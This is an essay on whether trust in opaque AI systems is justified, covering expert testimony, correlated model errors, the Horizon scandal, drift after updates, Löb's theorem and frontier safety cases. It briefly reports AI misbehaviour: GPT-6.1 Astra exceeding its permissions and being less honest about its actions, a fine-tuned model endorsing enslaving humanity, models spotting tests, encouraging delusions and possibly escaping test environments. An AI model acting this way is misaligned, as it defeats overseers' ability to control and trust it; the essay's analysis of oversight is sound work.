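A minister who can't settle the pension question herself has to trust someone else's answer, just as she trusts a doctor who prescribes her a drug. The reply from existing trust depends on this trust being justified. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what could justify it, and only part of that justification applies to AI systems.

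### Knowledge from other people's evidence

Hardwig (1985) opened *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that a layperson can still have good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons to believe it. Her reasons are about the expert, for instance that he has done the necessary research. She may not understand his reasons even when she hears them.

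Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after others had put a similar amount of work into the equipment. Five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Anyone who tried to do the whole experiment alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something through other people's evidence, or only the group knows it.

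Hardwig also concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise objections, but she should let the experts judge them. He made an exception for when she has reason to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that she relies on the expert's character as well as his competence, because an expert who is careless or overestimates what he knows can mislead her without lying.

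Hardwig's account allows people to rely on something opaque, since the layperson can't follow the expert's reasoning. But he thought that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. When a doctor relies on a colleague who relies on a drug trial, the people who ran the trial have the evidence, but it is less clear who has it when she relies on a neural network's reading of a scan.

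### Evidence about an expert

Hardwig thought a layperson might have to suspend judgement when the best experts disagree. Alvin Goldman was slightly more hopeful in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between two experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and licences), the experts' own interests and biases, and their track records.

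A layperson usually can't judge an expert's premises, but she can observe how experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Goldman gave less weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without being better informed. Language models answer quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, whether or not they are right, so fluency is even weaker evidence in their case. A model's failure to answer another model's objection can still be informative.

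Credentials are also weaker evidence of competence for AI systems than for people. A medical exam covers a small sample of what a doctor needs to know. People can rely on it partly because those who pass have usually spent years with patients and have ordinary abilities the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question. A model might pass without these abilities, or because its training data contained the questions.

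Evidence about experts' interests also applies well to AI systems, though the interests are mostly the developer's. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company that reports on the safety of its own model has a similar interest in the result. Goldman also warns that a whole research community might exaggerate its findings to attract funding. Laypeople would struggle to detect this because the experts they consult would share the bias.

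Goldman (2001) thought that track records might be the best evidence that someone is an expert. Most people today can't tell whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must know something that other people don't, and laypeople can work this out without learning astronomy. Testers can build a track record for a model by giving it thousands of questions with known answers, while a juror usually can't find out how often an expert witness has been right. However, Duede (2022) thinks that neither past success alone nor the usual grounds for relying on instruments or experts can justify scientists in relying on deep learning models. And on questions without clear answers, such as what the retirement age should be, people may never be able to see who was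 right.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* disputes that laypeople can justifiably choose between rival experts in Goldman's way. If that is right, the reply from existing trust has less support, because some of the reliance it cites is unjustified. But most everyday reliance doesn't involve choosing between rival experts. Nearly all doctors agree, for example, that antibiotics don't cure colds.

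### When agreement is evidence

Goldman was wary of counting experts. A guru's hundredth follower adds nothing to what the guru believes, and neither does the fourth person to repeat a rumour. He made this precise with probabilities. Suppose that radiologist X calls a lump cancerous and radiologist Y agrees. The odds that it is cancer are then

odds beforehand × P(X says cancer | cancer) / P(X says cancer | harmless) × P(Y agrees | X says cancer, cancer) / P(Y agrees | X says cancer, harmless)

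If X calls 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless lumps cancerous, a cancer diagnosis from X multiplies the odds of cancer by 9. A lump that was as likely as not to be cancer now has a 90% probability of being cancer. If Y is equally accurate and errs independently, her agreement multiplies the odds by 9 again, and the probability rises to about 99%. But if Y signs whatever X writes, her agreement leaves the probability at 90%. The same is true if Y agrees only 40% of the time, provided she is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. If Y reads X's report first but thinks about it, and agrees with 95% of X's correct cancer diagnoses and 60% of the mistaken ones, her agreement raises the probability only to about 93%.

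In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that opinions which aren't independent can sometimes add evidence. This could happen, for example, if a guru's followers chose the guru carefully. If a hundred surgeons go to the same colleague for their own operations, their choice is good evidence of her skill, even if they know nothing about her methods beyond what she has told them. People who all use the same chatbot may have chosen it because it came with their phone, in which case their choice is much weaker evidence that it is reliable.

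The same reasoning applies to reviewers who look for flaws. Suppose that three people review a design and each misses 10% of its flaws. If their misses are independent, the share that escapes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one flaw in a thousand. Now suppose that 5% of flaws are of a kind that none of them can see. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but about 5% of flaws escape all three, which is 50 times as many. Ten more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't help. Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either, since each has the same miss rate in both cases. To find it, somebody has to compare which flaws they miss, using some flaws that were discovered in another way.

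Language models share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. So choosing the best models as reviewers may mean choosing ones that make similar mistakes.

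The 60% figure doesn't show how often two models are wrong together, and part of it may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. But other results support the same conclusion. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river and most of the rest to a weaver. Both metaphors are fine, but the overlap suggests that a minister who asks five models about pensions, or any other question with many defensible answers, may get something closer to one opinion than to five.

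Human experts also share blind spots, because they read the same textbooks. But a hospital can seek out a doctor who trained elsewhere, whereas a model from another company may have learned from much of the same text.

### Koskinen's broken chain

Koskinen thinks opaque AI breaks the chains Hardwig described. She distinguishes trust from reliance. People who rely on a rope may be disappointed when it breaks, but only another person can betray them. Many philosophers of science hold that scientists have to trust one another in this stronger sense. Scientists can't repeat all their colleagues' work, so they depend on those colleagues not to fake data, cut corners or steal ideas. Institutions such as peer review reduce the need for trust, but scientists then have to trust the reviewers.

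On this view, scientists can use instruments they don't understand as long as someone else understands them, answers for them and deserves trust. When people cross a bridge, they are trusting its engineers. Koskinen argues that no one understands a neural network well enough to take full responsibility for it. This includes responsibility for the value judgements built into its results, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer tumours. She gives the example of a small printed patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might not notice a subtler mistake that mattered just as much.

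She also answers the objection that researchers' own minds are opaque. In science, a claim needs a justification that other people can examine, however the researcher came to think of it. For example, historians know how unreliable memory is, so they look for documents. She doesn't object to scientists using opaque AI to come up with hypotheses that they then test by other means, but she sees a problem when the AI's output is itself the justification.

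Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that responsibility doesn't require full understanding. Parents can't explain everything that goes on in their three-year-old's brain, but they are commonly liable for damage the child does. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds, so by Koskinen's standard nobody could answer for their conclusions. Peters thinks developers can be responsible for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. He worries that a stricter standard would excuse AI companies from responsibility for their products.

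The example of the child shows that someone can owe compensation for what they don't understand, but the parents' liability is no reason to believe what the child says. Peters's second point is better. He argues that researchers may rationalise after the fact, much as software does when it generates explanations for an opaque model. Koskinen has a partial answer, which is that a good argument in a paper supports its conclusion even if the author reached it by a hunch. A generated explanation is usually a claim about what the model did, and even an accurate one doesn't show that the model was right. In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) stresses that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable in purely human science too. That is true, but it doesn't show that science relying on AI has a similar amount.

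The strongest reply to Koskinen is that tests can supply the public justification. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have properly established that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. His example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020, Google DeepMind entered it in a contest to predict protein shapes from chemical sequences, using proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its predictions were often about as accurate as the measurements. The organisers didn't need to understand the network, but they could take responsibility for the contest, and anyone could examine how they had scored it. The chain of authority therefore ends with the people who have the evidence about the network's reliability.

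I think this succeeds where such a contest is possible, but it leaves open whether predictions unlike those in the contest are reliable. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, and run experiments much later. Those experiments would expose a bad prediction, at some cost. A doctor often can't wait for a check like that. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that when the stakes are high, a doctor who uses an opaque system doesn't gain knowledge from its output, even if she has evidence that the system is reliable. She may still be justified in acting on the output, since people often act sensibly on less than knowledge.

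### What institutions add

Both sides accept that scientists have to police one another. Other institutions do the same, and five features give outsiders a reason to rely on an institution whose work they can't follow:

- *Independent checks.* A pharmacist who notices that a prescription is ten times the usual dose can refuse to fill it, however confident the doctor is.
- *Sanctions.* A surgeon who operates drunk can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful when no one is watching.
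- *Limited power.* If a loan officer can lend at most £50,000 without a second signature, her worst mistake costs the bank at most £50,000.
- *Rivals with a reason to expose errors.* Opposing lawyers, competing laboratories and journalists all gain from finding a mistake.
- *Means of correction.* Courts hear appeals, journals retract papers and manufacturers recall cars.

None of these features requires anyone to understand how a person or a machine reaches its decisions, so all of them could apply to AI. A fine won't deter a model the way it deters a surgeon, but it can deter the company that sells the model. Engineers can limit a model's permissions more exactly than a bank can limit a loan officer's. If a model makes a mistake, its developer can try to correct every copy at once. But these features make reliance reasonable only if they are in place, and people can trust an institution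 for years without them.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make good any shortfall that was their fault, and the Post Office generally treated an unexplained shortfall as their fault. When Horizon showed a shortfall, many of them paid the difference out of their savings. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of others for theft, fraud or false accounting.

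Some of the missing money had never existed. In 2015, for example, a branch employee recorded an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen didn't respond properly, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The software then showed the branch as £24,000 short.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England who used computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law, recommended dropping this requirement in 1997, partly because it was becoming impractical to examine all the workings of a computer. Parliament passed the change in 1999. Once it took effect, courts presumed that a computer was working properly, so defendants had to produce evidence that something might be wrong with Horizon.

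They could hardly do this, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which defendants didn't see. Many subpostmasters later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. For years the Post Office falsely denied that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked the court for more of Horizon's records. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

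The Post Office lacked nearly everything on the list above. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. Its auditors counted the cash in a branch and compared it with Horizon's figure, so their check depended on the software they should have been checking. Guilty pleas weren't independent evidence either, because many people pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, but every conviction still made Horizon look more reliable.

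Horizon also handled the great majority of transactions correctly, which made the accusations seem more plausible than they were. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and that the software wrongly reports a large shortfall in one account out of 10,000, or about 14 a year. If real thefts of this size are equally rare, half of the subpostmasters with a reported shortfall are innocent, even though the software gets 99.99% of accounts right.

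Courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon's data between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. The faults came out because people outside the institution kept investigating. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that the Post Office had hired under pressure from members of parliament, reported in 2013 that two faults had affected 76 branches. A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, then sued the Post Office and obtained Fujitsu's error records. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that its first version had not been remotely robust. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

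The Horizon case counts against the first premise of the reply from existing trust, at least as people often use it. Courts, ministers and the public relied on Horizon for years without being able to audit it, and they were not justified in doing so. The fact that people already rely on an opaque system is therefore no evidence that they should. Defenders of the reply have to show that each of their examples has a good record or good safeguards. Lithium has a good record from trials, but in the Horizon cases that went to court, nobody had tested whether the shortfalls the system showed were real.

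The Horizon case doesn't give the argument from complexity much support either. The system was large and complicated, but engineers had already found and recorded many of its faults. Experts who got the records could show that the software was unreliable without following every step of every transaction. The main obstacle was that the people with the evidence didn't share it, as Kroll would have predicted. The case does show the danger of drawing a bad inference from complexity. The Law Commission started from the premise that nobody can fully examine a computer, and its reasoning led to courts presuming that computers worked.

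### Outside evaluators and audit laws

Like the Post Office, AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Evaluators inside a company could see things that outsiders now mostly learn from the press, such as the internal tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its permissions. How much they find will depend on their access. In Anthropic's blind audit, the only team that failed was the one without access to the model's weights and training data. Evaluators who work inside a company but lack that access would be in much the same position.

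It matters just as much whether evaluators can publish what they find and whether the company can dismiss them. The Post Office gave Second Sight notice in March 2015, shortly before the firm was due to deliver its final report. If an evaluator depends on the company for her next contract, Goldman would tell laypeople to take that interest into account. And if embedded evaluators use AI tools to read the company's records, those tools should probably not be built on the model under evaluation, because models often share mistakes.

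A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge when it becomes inconvenient. Illinois's audit law matters because a legal duty is harder to drop. But an auditor may only check whether a company has followed its own safety plan, rather than examine how its system reaches decisions. For that check, she needs documents and interviews but not the model itself. Such an audit could reveal that a company skipped its tests, but not that its tests were poor.

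Access to documents would have been enough to expose Horizon's faults, because Fujitsu's engineers had recorded them. A neural network can also have faults that no test has revealed yet, and nobody has a record of those. To find them, an auditor needs to be able to run the model, choose her own tests and, ideally, look at the weights.

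## Whether a check stays valid as the system and its uses change

Suppose an auditor gets all the access she needs, runs her own tests and finds nothing wrong. Her report covers only the version of the model and the uses she tested. A week later, the developer may retrain the model, or a customer may connect it to the company's bank account.

### How a sound check goes out of date

The most obvious reason a check stops being valid is that the system has changed. Developers update models without renaming them, and businesses train them further on their own material (*fine-tuning*). Some chatbots also store notes about earlier conversations. These notes become part of the model's input, so they can change its answers even if its weights stay fixed.

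Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. A tester who had rechecked only the model's coding would have missed this.

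A check can also stop being valid because the system's surroundings change. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They tested GPT-4o in the chat window and through the API, which programmers use. OpenAI presented the two as nearly the same model, but GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging delusions, through the API. It suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat window. Most researchers test through the API, although most people use the chat window.

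Finally, a system may gain power, so that old errors have new consequences. Suppose a model does something it shouldn't in one action out of 1,000. If it takes 10 actions per conversation, about 1% of conversations contain such an error. If people let it work alone for 2,000 actions at a time, about 86% of its jobs contain one, although its error rate per action hasn't changed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI. When staff used a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access.

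### What researchers have measured

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about the same as guessing.

Much of the drop came from a change in response style. The researchers had told the model to think step by step, but the June version usually just answered yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version got only 60% right.

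Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the first version of the study had used only prime numbers. Normal Tech tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could really do the task. Chen and colleagues later included as many composite numbers as primes and still found the drop. These results are compatible because Normal Tech had left out numbers with a factor below 30, and about 95% of the composite numbers in the range have one. The March version could apparently spot easy composites when it wrote out its steps, but not hard ones.

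The programming results show even more clearly that a model's ability can improve while changes in its style make its output harder to use. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. A company that fed the June output straight into other software would still have run into failures.

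Average scores can hide changes too. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by only about four percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed. Some of this is ordinary randomness. When Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, 3% to 7% of its answers differed, depending on the version. Between versions, 27% of its answers changed. They report that *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT's scores on common benchmarks, found that most shifts were below 5%. James Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether these models are getting better or worse.

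More recent studies have found large changes in behaviour that matters for safety. Kirgis and colleagues repeated another project's August 2025 tests of GPT-5, using the same 14 opening prompts and model name. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but by early October the ratio had roughly reversed. This was an improvement, but nobody relying on the August results would have known about it. The sample was small, and the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

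In *DelusionEval* (2026), the rate of delusional behaviour rose from 32% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% in GPT-5.4. So a newer version can be worse or much better than the old one, and testing the old one doesn't show which.

### Telling drift from noise

Kaplan thinks that many studies of drift don't show whether the change they report is real. In his example, the rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers from each version, that is 4 bad answers against 9, which could easily be chance. A tester would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual level of statistical significance.

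He therefore calibrates his test by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then measuring changes of known strength. He produces these changes by fine-tuning two small models on medical advice and varying how much of it is subtly harmful. The test questions cover topics such as whether the model would seek extra resources or accept being switched off.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved normally when three-quarters of the advice in its training was harmful, and the change became visible only at 90%. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately and in small models, so it is unclear how often it happens in products. But operators commonly shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its tests and then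 misbehave after an operator changes this setting.

### Predicting whether safety will survive a change

Gumbau Mezquita argues in the second part of his June preprint that no general procedure can determine before an update whether a system that modifies itself will stay safe.

He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. He assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour, that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Whether a program matches its successor in safety then depends only on the program's behaviour, and some programs match while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

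Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program has the desired property if it gives an answer for every input. The update rule produces a next version that never answers unless the input is 0. So if we know that a program has the property, we also know that its next version won't. The only thing no algorithm can determine here is whether the original program has the property.

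His conclusion is true for other rules, though. Suppose that on request number *n*, an insulin pump runs some program A for *n* steps, then delivers 7 units if A has stopped and 5 if it hasn't. The pump never delivers more than 10 units, so we know it is safe. If the update replaces every dose of 7 with a dose of 50, the new version is safe if and only if A never stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every A.

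Like the limits on checking a fixed system, this doesn't stop people from proving things about particular updates. If every version of the program ends by cutting any dose above 10 units to 10, the pump will never exceed that limit, even if the rest of the program rewrites itself every night. This guarantee covers only a narrow kind of safety, but it is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's view that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting certificates.

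### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A different problem arises if an AI system has to approve its own successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only when it can prove, in a formal system F, that the action will serve its goal. Suppose it could build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, since the successor is meant to handle situations the agent hasn't worked through. But it knows that the successor will act only on proofs in F, so it would be enough for the agent to prove that whatever F proves about such actions is true.

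Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents this. It states that if F can prove "if F proves S, then S is true", then F can already prove S. The proof is short:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to F as an axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that F doesn't prove S.
3. If F doesn't prove S, adding "S is false" causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system can prove that it is itself consistent.
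4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So "S is false" contradicts F, which means that F proves S.

An agent that reasons in F can therefore trust F about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is good. It can't endorse its successor in general, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does.

The agent can get around this by reasoning in a stronger system, made up of F and an axiom that everything F proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses F. But each successor has to use a weaker system than the agent that approved it. If the first agent starts with ten such axioms, each applying to the system formed by F and the earlier axioms, they run out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this loss, but thought they had solved the underlying problem only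 partially.

Another approach uses probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and shows that a reasoner using it comes to trust its own future probabilities. The method requires far too much computation to be practical, and trusting a successor's mathematics is different from trusting its goals.

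The obstacle applies to agents that accept only proof, and no frontier model works this way. People can't prove their own reasoning sound either, yet they hand over jobs to successors whose work they have seen. A developer can also test a new model without asking the old one to endorse it. An agent that does require proof could prove something narrower, such as that its successor's doses will be subject to the 10-unit limit, since this doesn't depend on how the successor reasons.

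### Restricting changes or checking every version

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if engineers restrict which changes a system can make, though this reduces its ability to improve itself. He also discusses making the system stop after each change until a verifier has approved the new version. If it keeps running in the meantime, the version in use is unchecked until the verifier finishes. With ordinary software, the old version can usually stay in service during the check. If the old version is still safe, this avoids both stopping the system and running an unchecked version.

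He objects that certifying each version separately never certifies that safety will last. That is true, but a hospital that uses each version only after it has passed doesn't need such a certificate. The more serious problem is that real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose that every new version is in fact dangerous and each check has a one in 1,000 chance of passing it. Over 50 versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 5%. So frequent updates require stricter checks, even if each update is small.

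### Rofecoxib

Regulators already have to recheck products whose dangers show up only in use. In 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The studies before approval, in which about 5,000 patients took the drug, hadn't shown an increased risk of heart attacks.

In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis found several times as many heart attacks among those on rofecoxib as among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen might have protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it. The FDA and Merck didn't add the results to the drug's label until April 2002.

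The trial that ended sales was meant to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. Of roughly 2,600 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo, which works out to 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after some 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

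After approval, the FDA relied heavily on doctors and companies to report suspected side effects. Such reports work well for detecting unusual reactions but badly for detecting a rise in common illnesses. A doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib would have seen less than one extra event a year, among older people who often have heart attacks anyway, so it took a comparison group to reveal the difference. Peter Jüni and colleagues argued in 2004 that combining the existing trials could have shown the danger by the end of 2000, but no rule required anyone to combine them or to stop sales at a set level of risk.

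The FDA could have started proceedings to withdraw its approval, but Merck acted first. At the time, the agency had to negotiate label changes, which helps explain the delay before 2002. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to order new safety warnings and require further studies when new evidence suggests a serious risk.

If an update made a model's medical advice slightly worse, the harm could go unnoticed for the same reason rofecoxib's did. Patients get worse for many reasons, and few people would suspect the update. To detect the harm, somebody would have to keep a comparison group on the old version.

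### Change control plans

A drug stays the same after approval, but a manufacturer may want to retrain an AI medical device every few months. The FDA used to handle significant changes mainly by requiring a new application for each. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, which is part of the original application, the manufacturer describes future changes, how it will make and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

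Suppose a device looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a separate set of scans, without more false alarms. The manufacturer has to run this test on every new version and can't release one that fails. If it wants to use the device for a different disease, the plan doesn't cover that change and it has to go back to the FDA. Manufacturers also have to report deaths and serious injuries their devices may have caused, and the FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm.

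These plans restrict changes to the device and require a check of every version. Their weakness is that they cover only changes to the device. If a hospital starts treating younger patients, the device may become less accurate even though nobody has modified it, so somebody also has to monitor its results in use.

A plan of this kind would suit a hospital chatbot that answers questions about appointments. Writing one for a new frontier model would be much harder, because the manufacturer must know in advance what will change and what the product is for. Developers often learn what a frontier model can do only after training it, and users may ask it for almost anything.

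### Rechecking frontier models

The leading AI companies' policies call for tests during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* reported that an early draft of OpenAI's policy called for testing for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. This schedule makes sense for finding new abilities, but a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far less than a doubling of computing power.

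OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes programs that inspect a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff then can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. This is much faster than the five years it took to stop sales of rofecoxib. But the system looks for events such as data theft and unauthorised access, so it would probably not detect that a model's medical advice had become slightly worse.

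The company that makes an AI system has most of the power to stop it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Merck's managers also decided when to withdraw the drug rofecoxib, but the FDA could have acted if they hadn't.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed basing decisions about frontier training on *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use them to justify developing a model as well as releasing it. Requiring one before a training run continues would put the burden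 of proof on whoever wants to continue it.

OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that they concern alignment, containment and monitoring, and would require training to stop if a model recognised tests more often than set limits allow. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November it had introduced them and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

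A good safety case would help with changing systems because it states its assumptions. If it assumes that a model has no internet access, people can tell that the argument no longer holds once somebody connects the model to the internet, without waiting for an accident. Assumptions about a model's abilities are harder to handle. A model might become able to escape from its test environment during training, so an argument that was sound at the start of a training run can fail before the end. The safety case should therefore state the level of ability at which it stops being valid, and the developer should test for that level during the run.

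Whether developers can finish rechecking a system before its next version arrives depends on what they are looking for. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions in OpenAI's tests and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. OpenAI finished the tests in time to stop the release, even though it was due only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Developers can also run millions of short tests at once if they have enough computers.

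Testing can't speed up harms that take months to develop in people. If a chatbot makes some users delusional after six months, and the developer replaces it every two months, no version will be in use long enough to reveal the problem. Researchers could still learn something about the series as a whole, but only if the versions were similar enough. Wiener's worry that understanding would come too late applies here, even if the eventual findings are correct.

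Developers can choose to wait. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it held its largest planned run while it collected evidence from smaller ones. It also kept many other Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements. Waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors don't wait too, which is why Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond to the cancelled release by holding back its own most capable models for a while.

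Customers have less control. A hospital can keep using an old version while it checks the new one, but only until the developer withdraws the old one. In 2023, Normal Tech noted that OpenAI maintained old versions for only a few months. If checking the new version takes six months, the hospital may have to choose between using an unchecked model and using none. It could avoid this by running a model whose weights it holds, though it would then also have to find and fix that model's faults.
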